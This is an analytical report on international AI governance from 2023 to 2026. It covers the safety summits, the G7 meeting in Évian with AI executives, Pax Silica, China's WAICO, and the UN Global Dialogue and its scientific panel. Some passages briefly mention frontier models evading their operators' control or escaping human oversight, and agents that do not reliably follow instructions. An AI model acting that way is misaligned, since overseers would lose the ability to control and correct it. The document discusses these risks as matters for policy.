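The hosts wanted different things from their summits. Britain convened the first one to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). During the summit, Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Britain could lead in testing dangerous models without having a large developer of its own. The UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* announced talks in Seoul on innovation and sharing AI's benefits as well as safety.

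France had Mistral to promote, and President Emmanuel Macron used the Paris summit to announce about €109 billion of AI investment in France. India admitted 300,000 people to its summit and promoted its own public digital services. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) calls the Indian summit "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". Nolan's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports a $200 billion boost for India.

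The summits' shift away from "safety" began before Trump returned to office in January 2025. The Seoul Declaration already refers to the coming "AI Action Summit", so France had dropped "safety" from the title by May 2024, six months before Trump won the election. His vice-president, JD Vance, later told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, Reuters reported. But France did not write the summit's text to suit the Trump administration, since the United States refused to sign it.

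American influence is more plausible in New Delhi. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, led the American delegation and said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios, 2026). He called climate and equity "ideological, risk-focused obsessions". The declaration his government endorsed recommends energy efficiency without mentioning climate change and creates no body with authority over states. Brookings suggests that the administration may accept voluntary cooperation even though it opposes binding rules. However, India also wanted the support of China, Russia and dozens of other countries, so it would have had reason to write such a text for any American president.

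The negotiators had finished most of their work before the summit opened. A revised draft that the Council of the EU circulated on 10 February, *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is almost identical to the final text. If someone removed a passage on catastrophic risk, they did so before that draft, but India may never have written one.

Developing countries were a third source of pressure. According to the United Nations, António Guterres warned at the Paris summit of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots". Brookings attributes the shift from safety to adoption partly to many countries' fear that economic barriers, regulation or unsuitable systems will exclude them. Such countries may think that a summit about the dangers of models they cannot afford has the wrong priorities.

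But exclusion is only one of their worries. Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024), in *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the main AI risks in the global South come from long-standing patterns of extraction, exclusion and marginalisation. They cite software for planning road repairs that worked poorly in Tanzania because its developers had trained it on smooth American and European roads. They also describe contract workers in Kenya, India and the Philippines who review horrific material for AI companies, often with little psychological support. The New Delhi declaration addresses access and local needs, but mentions neither these workers nor contracts that tie a country to one foreign supplier. Pressure from developing countries therefore explains why access came first, but not why the text names so few harms of any kind.

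Across the whole series of summits, the hosts' interests fit the choice of subject best. Which leading states took part does not predict the subject, since the United States and China endorsed both the Bletchley text, which warned of catastrophe, and the New Delhi text, which did not. In New Delhi, the host's wish for investment, the American dislike of rules and the demand for access all favoured a similar document, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

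Safety remained on the summits' agenda. In New Delhi, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the International AI Safety Report, presented its findings. But governments were now asking companies for different commitments. At the Seoul summit, developers had promised to publish how they would handle severe risks. In New Delhi, their promises included providing evidence on how people use AI, to help policymakers study jobs and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*.

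### Executives at the G7 table in Évian

The leaders of the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States) met in Évian-les-Bains, in the French Alps, on 15–17 June 2026, three days after Washington barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models. For a working lunch on the last day, France invited Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Alexandr Wang of Meta, Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Marc Benioff of Salesforce. It also invited the heads of smaller AI companies from Canada, Germany, Italy, Japan and Britain, according to *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026).

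Tanner and colleagues call the invitation unprecedented, although it had one partial precedent. As Kirton (2026) points out in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, G7 leaders held a formal session with internet executives at Deauville in 2011.

Axios' *New global order* (2026) reports that Trump sat between Altman and Hassabis, and Macron between Amodei and Benioff. Altman also met separately with many of the leaders, who repeatedly told him they wanted AI companies to be dependable partners.

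France included India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt as partner countries, but most of the UN's 193 members had no part in the summit. Amodei, by contrast, was in a room with Trump and with Lutnick, who had signed the June order against his company.

At the lunch, Amodei and Hassabis called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules, an idea Canada supported, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026). Quartz (2026) reported that Amodei also wanted coordinated limits on chip exports to China and a shared framework for access to the most powerful models. Altman proposed an international forum to set testing standards and provide impartial analysis of risks.

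Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said common standards could offer other countries a "pathway helping to ensure ongoing and continued access to the frontier models", according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). News Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reported that the leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to let foreign countries or companies use advanced American models despite the June restrictions. A government without a frontier developer might therefore have to join the standards talks to get access. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, had said days earlier that sovereignty required "unhindered access to AI" and that the Anthropic order showed the need to diversify.

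There is a reasonable case for having the executives there, since they know more than any leader about what the next models will do. Altman also told the leaders not to cede their responsibilities "to AI labs like mine". But the executives' proposals also affect their businesses. Limits on chips would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors as well as the Chinese army. The lunch was closed to the press, so outsiders had to rely on leaks and the companies' own accounts. The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, says changes in how the G7 works raise "profound questions about legitimacy" and representation, even if they make it more responsive.

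By July the three executives had settled on different models of oversight, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares:

- Amodei wants a US federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a model's release.
- Hassabis prefers a standards body that the industry pays for and the US government oversees. It would begin with voluntary reviews and could later make them a condition of selling a model.
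- Altman suggests a US-led international forum, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to certify countries and companies.

Under Amodei's and Hassabis's plans, an American body would make decisions that affect users everywhere. Altman's plan gives other governments a place in a forum, but the forum would use access to models and markets to make them comply. None of the three plans gives countries that depend on American models an equal vote on which risks matter.

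### The risks in the G7 declarations

Very little of this reached the texts the leaders adopted. The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) covers frontier AI in part of one paragraph. In it, the leaders ask finance ministers and central bankers to discuss risks and opportunities, including those for banks, productivity and jobs. They also ask the G7's cyber experts to share more information "in light of the recent developments" in frontier models, presumably a reference to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos.

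The G7 devoted a whole declaration to children's safety. The *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026) covers chatbots that harm children's well-being, sexual deepfakes, child abuse material and recruitment by extremists. It supports shared data, "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) cites these words as an agreement on AI in general, but in the declaration they concern only the safety of minors.

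The two texts do not mention biological weapons, loss of control, military AI or the American restrictions that had dominated the discussion. Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders' declarations also do not refer to the G7's code of conduct process for advanced AI. Macron, the host, called for stronger international regulation at the close of the summit, according to Newswav's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards*. Leaders often find it easier to agree on protecting children than on limiting an industry, and a text that criticised the June order would have needed Trump's approval.

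The G7 digital ministers' meeting in May gives clearer evidence of American influence. Ministers disagreed with the United States over AI's effect on the environment, and the final text covered only energy consumption, according to CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026). By attending and objecting, the United States narrowed the subject but did not remove it. A wider assessment of environmental damage might have included water, mining and discarded hardware.

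### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply of semiconductors, AI technology and the rare earth metals used in electronics. Its founding declaration is non-binding. India signed it during the New Delhi summit, along with a bilateral partnership that calls for an approach to AI "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship", according to Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026*.

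At a second summit in Washington on 25–26 June, ten more partners joined, including Germany, the Netherlands, Chile, Kazakhstan and the EU, bringing the total to 24. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. The United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement supporting policies that promote growth through AI.

The main danger on this agenda is that a rival or a crisis could interrupt supplies. The first practical project is a system for certifying and tracking shipments of chips and minerals, starting with Panama's ports. The State Department expects to fund three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million. Tracking could help detect smuggled chips, but it doesn't address the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon or evades its operators' control.

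At an expert discussion that Tanner and colleagues organised on 23 July, several participants doubted that Pax Silica had much to offer, because it had no public plan. They also said that many signatories wanted reassurance about access to American frontier models after the shutdown of Fable 5. In February Kratsios had promised countries that bought American AI infrastructure, "They build it; it's yours," but four months later his government showed that a country could own the data centre and still lose access to the newest model.

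### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders later that year. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it. Officials plan to put its headquarters in Shanghai.

China presents the organisation as a partner for countries that want to develop AI themselves and close the "intelligence gap", rather than as an exclusive club. China's economic planning agency also published a cooperation plan at the conference, covering eight areas that include computing, open ecosystems and "security governance". China's programme therefore includes safety but focuses on capacity-building.

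| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States | China |
| Signatories | 24 by June 2026 | 29 in July 2026 |
| Main problem it addresses | Insecure supply chains | Unequal access to AI |
| What members hope to gain | Chips, investment, access to American models | Technology, skills, a larger voice |
| Main criticism | No public plan | No clear commitments |

No Western country signed the WAICO agreement, and few African countries did. The experts at the July discussion saw the agreement more as a display than as a set of promises, and thought China had so far helped other countries mostly by releasing open-weight models. A ministry can download these models even if its country hasn't joined WAICO, which makes membership less valuable. The models also give China a response to the June order, because nobody can withdraw them.

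The two powers are competing for roughly the same undecided countries with offers of technology, money or a place in a supply chain. A long list of restrictions is unlikely to attract these countries. That may explain why neither grouping has made catastrophic risk its main subject, even though American and Chinese officials both work on it at home. The participants in July noted that Chinese AI law already uses the risk categories of the international safety reports: misuse, malfunction and harm to whole systems. They disagreed about whether Beijing would take catastrophic risk seriously before it saw evidence of AI as capable as people.

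### Direct talks between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit. American officials raised China's misuse of AI and Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on technology, so each side put the other's behaviour on the agenda. That November, Biden and Xi issued a statement on nuclear weapons, addressing a risk that concerned both countries equally.

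The 2026 summit documents do not show whether the Trump administration has continued such talks, or which risks any talks have covered. The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February, but it contains no commitments on misuse or control. In July, the experts convened by Tanner and colleagues still considered US-China distrust an obstacle, and they doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much in the autumn unless the two countries cooperated on specific issues.

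They suggested two topics: how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models, and how to report AI risks that could spread through the financial system. These are good candidates because neither China nor the United States can deal with them alone. A criminal in a third country can use a Chinese open-weight model against an American bank, and a failure there could reach Chinese lenders within hours. An agreement to warn each other would not require either government to slow down its developers or reveal how its armed forces use those developers' models.

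## The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance and its scientific panel

Leading states chose the guests and most of the subjects at the summits they convened. In August 2025 the United Nations created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days in which all 193 member states have an equal seat and which is open to companies, researchers and campaigners. It also created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members and reports to each Dialogue. Governments had agreed to create both bodies in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital technology.

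Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets the rules for the Dialogue. The Assembly's president appoints two co-chairs for each Dialogue, who must come from one developing and one developed country. The co-chairs choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards, which gives them some of the power that Britain, France and India had over their own summits. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first Dialogue. The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will chair the second, in New York in May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

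### How the resolution came to exclude military AI

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations, which began in January 2025. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), a summary of states' early ideas, did not exclude military AI. The second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) used the phrase "non-military domain" only to describe the 2024 Compact. The next draft applied the phrase to the resolution itself, and the draft of 17 July extended it to everything the panel and the Dialogue do.

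| Text (2025) | Military AI | Capacity-building | The panel's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February, elements paper | Not excluded | Sharing of training programmes | Assess capabilities and risks, give early warnings |
| 4 June, second revision | Compact described as non-military | Two words: "capacity gaps" | Synthesise existing research |
| 24 June, third revision | Resolution "focuses on" civilian AI | Access to applications, high-performance computing and skills | Synthesise existing research |
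| 26 August, adopted text | Panel and Dialogue "limited to" civilian AI | As on 24 June | Synthesise existing research |

The drafts don't record which state asked for the limit, and no public account appears to name one. Part of it probably came from earlier UN texts. The Compact covered only civilian matters, and the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, the 2024 resolution that the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored, excludes civilian AI. A drafter who wanted to keep civilian and military AI separate would have written a similar sentence. But this doesn't explain why the wording became stricter twice after 4 June, so some delegation presumably pressed for the changes.

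Russia may have asked for the military exclusion. In June 2026 it insisted that the panel's work should be purely non-military, though it could have been defending a limit that another state proposed. The United States may also have asked for the exclusion. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that on the day the AI resolution passed by consensus, the United States demanded a vote on a different text, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and was the only state to oppose it. Since the United States was willing to object alone, it must have found the AI resolution at least tolerable. That does not establish that the military exclusion was the reason, or that the United States had asked for it.

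The drafts contain better evidence of developing countries' influence. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), by the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital, reported on 17 June that the G77 and China could not support the existing draft. The G77, a UN negotiating group of 134 developing countries, wanted more support for developing countries and a stronger role for governments. A week later, the new draft had a much longer passage on capacity-building and a new theme, open-source software and open models. Both stayed in the final text.

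### What the consultation measured

*UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), from ITU, the UN's agency for digital technology, reports on the 1,500 or more written submissions made before the first session. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups chose safety.

The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, published the form with its answers. The form listed the resolution's seven themes and asked respondents to choose at most four, not to rank them. The ranking therefore presumably reflects how often each group ticked each theme, but ITU gave no counts with it. If, for example, 100 governments replied, and 80 ticked capacity-building and 78 ticked safety, capacity-building would come first even though at least 58 governments had chosen both.

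The wording of the question also matters, because it asked about priorities for "urgent action and active engagement by your entity". The OECD chose the themes to which it could contribute. That is a reasonable reading of the question, but it has little to do with which danger is greatest. A government might likewise tick capacity-building because it runs training programmes or needs computers. And "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" could cover anything from a biased hiring tool to a model that escapes human control, so a high rank for safety need not mean concern about frontier models.

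The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies, academics and rights groups, reports in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent the largest share. The respondents were not a representative sample of world opinion.

Even so, the result counts against the idea that powerful states alone keep safety off international agendas. Most governments have no frontier developer to protect, and they could answer the form without Washington's or Beijing's consent. If governments as a group put capacity-building first, many of them probably wanted it for their own reasons. However, ITU did not separate the answers of leading states from the rest, and the form offered only the themes that remained after the negotiations, so a government whose main worry was military AI could not select it.

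### The first session, in Geneva

The Dialogue met on 6–7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 3,000 participants. The United States sent only working-level officials, who had no veto over the topics or the summary.

Delegates discussed four topics: AI's opportunities and implications, the gap between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight. Tanner and colleagues report that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, also raised the issue of controls on autonomous weapons, which fall outside the Dialogue's mandate, and called for "locked-in access" to AI for developing countries. Six days earlier, the US government had lifted the order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models. The G7 declarations had avoided that subject.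 According to a UN transcript of a later session, Guterres also wanted common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them.

The co-chairs' summary describes four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* condenses:

1. AI holds promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
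2. Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
3. Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter throughout an AI system's life.
4. No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The programme had a cluster on safe and trustworthy AI, but this account lists no separate area of convergence on it. The fourth point, on cooperation and compatible rules, may be what remained of that discussion. Safety produced less visible agreement than access or children's rights. In June the G7 leaders had also found it easier to agree on children than on frontier AI. The 163 delegations in Geneva found much the same subjects easy to agree on, even though no host was seeking endorsements.

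### What the scientific panel covers

The panel's members come from 33 countries and serve as individuals. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 from more than 2,600 candidates, and they published a preliminary report on 1 July. The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. They explained their work to governments on 19 June. The United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), a machine-made transcript, records the session.

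Seven working groups covered the science of AI; its uses in fields such as health and farming; the economy; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; culture and child safety; and management and capacity-building. The risks in the report include job losses, sexual exploitation of children, concentrated power and the poor performance of AI in most languages. It also covers AI agents that act without constant supervision. Bengio told governments that scientists do not yet know how to make sure such agents follow instructions. He added that the most advanced models now let people without expertise launch cyberattacks.

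The panel brought loss of control back before governments after it had disappeared from the summit declarations following Seoul. It did so even though one of its two co-chairs and many of its members come from the developing world. Ressa said that members from the global South pressed hard for attention to AI's opportunities, but that the scientists also recognised the dangers.

Global Partners Digital warned in 2025 that the military exclusion might leave out many dual-use systems, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. Bengio said the panel omitted strictly military applications but covered hacking by criminals and terrorists. The report can therefore cover a model's ability to break into a network when a gang uses it but not when an army does, though the model and its safeguards may be identical.

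The panel reached its findings by consensus. Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people with different views tend to agree only on the best-supported claims. But no member had a veto. Anyone who disagreed with a conclusion could have had the disagreement printed at the end, and nobody did. This is a better rule than the one that let Russia block a treaty mandate on autonomous weapons, although scientists can accept a recorded dissent more easily than governments can accept a law they don't want.

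Participants at a meeting after the Dialogue criticised the report for leading with opportunities and lacking language on bias and harm in particular settings, according to the Global Network Initiative. India, by contrast, had told the co-chairs that risks should not become the panel's sole focus.

### Why it makes no recommendations

The resolution calls for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", but several governments still asked for advice. The G77 and China asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", and China repeated the request in its own statement. India, which belongs to the G77, warned the panel against policy prescription.

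Bengio answered that recommending policies was not the panel's role and would quickly politicise it, and that governments could weigh the evidence against their own values at the Dialogue. The argument is sound for a body that needs the trust of China, India, Russia and the European Union. But findings without advice are most useful to governments with their own experts. The countries that asked for recommendations tend to have the fewest experts, and they may turn to a supplier or a larger state for advice instead.

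### Evidence on frontier models

The panel can only synthesise existing research. It has no laboratory and cannot require developers to hand over test results. Under the elements paper of February 2025, it would also have assessed AI's capabilities and given early warnings, but that language had been removed by June. Uganda still called the panel an "early warning system" in 2026, although the panel's mandate does not mention early warnings.

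For frontier models, the panel has several kinds of public evidence:

- It relied on the International AI Safety Report for its account of capabilities and risks. Bengio also led that report, so agreement between the two is weak confirmation.
- Britain's AI Security Institute publishes some of its test results, such as Mythos Preview's success in a simulated attack on a network.
- Developers report on their own practices. The OECD runs a voluntary reporting system for the G7, which drew 25 reports in its first round.
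- Anyone can test open-weight models, but these are some months behind the best closed ones.

AI developers and government agencies hold the most useful evidence. The US National Security Agency's tests of AI models' hacking ability are classified. CAISI, the American civilian testing body, works with developers on weaknesses that neither side would want to publish in full. The White House must review the Pentagon's test methods before they are published. Morocco's delegate said in June that governments had so far learned about AI from the companies creating it. The panel improves on this by comparing and checking public evidence, but for the newest models it still depends heavily on what the companies and agencies release.

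Bengio also described an "evidence gap". Studies of AI's effects take months or years, and companies release new models without waiting for the results. Even full access to developers' files would not remove that delay.

The resolution lets the panel consult outside experts informally, so a developer or testing institute could brief it on unpublished results. The panel would learn more, but readers could not check the evidence, and the developer would choose what to disclose. Britain suggested that capacity-building should include evaluation methods and shared tools rather than infrastructure alone. This would suit Uganda, which told the meeting that developing countries lack the basic scientific infrastructure to evaluate advanced systems. A few more national testing teams would also give the panel evidence that did not come through Washington, London or the companies.

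### Whether the panel is independent

Ressa told governments that independence had been contentious in the negotiations because developing countries knew what it meant to depend on systems they "did not build, cannot inspect, and do not control". The EU pointed out that many panel members have ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes, and asked how the panel manages conflicts of interest. Britain asked how members and non-members had shared the drafting.

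The co-chairs replied that members disclose their interests continually, that outsiders have little access to meetings and documents, and that any member can challenge the wording. These safeguards are sensible, but outsiders have to take them on trust, so they do not show outsiders that the panel is independent. The resolution requires members to disclose their interests but does not require the disclosures to be published, whereas donors who pay for delegates' travel must make their contributions public. The resolution also bars UN employees from membership but not employees of AI companies, and allows up to two members with the same affiliation. An earlier draft proposed an independent committee to help select members, but the second revision replaced it with a process that gave states more control, according to Global Partners Digital.

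Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for developers or have taken money from them. Stricter rules that excluded them all would make the panel look more independent, but might leave it with less expertise. Publishing each member's disclosures would keep much more of that expertise and let readers judge the members' independence for themselves.

### Whether developing countries can act as one bloc

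A July 2026 study from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that developing countries differ too much in capability to act as one bloc. The statements at the June meeting give this some support. Bangladesh feared that automation would destroy jobs in garment factories and outsourcing, and that dependence on large technology companies could be used to exert pressure. Nepal wanted standards for energy efficiency. The United Arab Emirates, which has money and data centres, asked about water and power for those centres. The G77 had made a single statement on behalf of all three, and of India and China, which then disagreed with each other about recommendations.

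The 2025 negotiations are the best evidence on the other side, since the group refused a draft and got a better one. But it was asking for computing power, skills and technology, which nearly every member wants and richer countries would mostly have to provide. Limits on AI are harder for the group to agree on, because some members hope to sell the technology and others only to buy it. This would help explain why capacity-building ranks so high whenever governments set priorities together. Poorer countries are not necessarily indifferent to safety, however. Kenya, for example, asked for independent oversight and systems that people can audit.

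### Whether equal seats changed the agenda

Guterres said the Dialogue "gives every country a seat at the table" for the first time, and this arguably made a difference. Small states chose the topics. Developing countries wrote computing power and open models into the mandate, and the summary calls for the capacity to develop and govern AI as well as use it. The American government had objected to climate and equity as subjects but could not stop delegates from discussing energy or unequal access. Governments also heard about loss of control from a panel that no leading state had convened.

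Governments had already put access first five months earlier in New Delhi, at a summit run by its host, so equal seats cannot have been the main cause of the change. Civil society also got less than the rules promised. Some organisations described consultations as "more monologue than dialogue", and the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* found few opportunities to engage directly with governments. CCIA, a technology industry association, wanted companies to take part "on equal footing with governments" (CCIA, 2026). This would bring in more practical knowledge but also strengthen firms that already have their own channels to Washington.

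A more serious objection is that the Dialogue gives countries equal seats but decides little. ITU acknowledges in its announcement that procurement rules and bilateral agreements already govern AI, and that countries with advanced AI sectors have done most to shape the existing frameworks. El Salvador can put access on the programme, but it cannot make the US Commerce Department consult it before restricting a model. It also cannot ask the Dialogue to examine what a developer has promised the Pentagon, because the mandate excludes that subject for all members.

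The seats may become more important in 2027, because the next co-chairs must hold negotiations between governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, at which the General Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. Governments that want the two bodies to examine military uses of frontier models could ask for a wider mandate at the review, but they would have to do so openly, as would any states that object.
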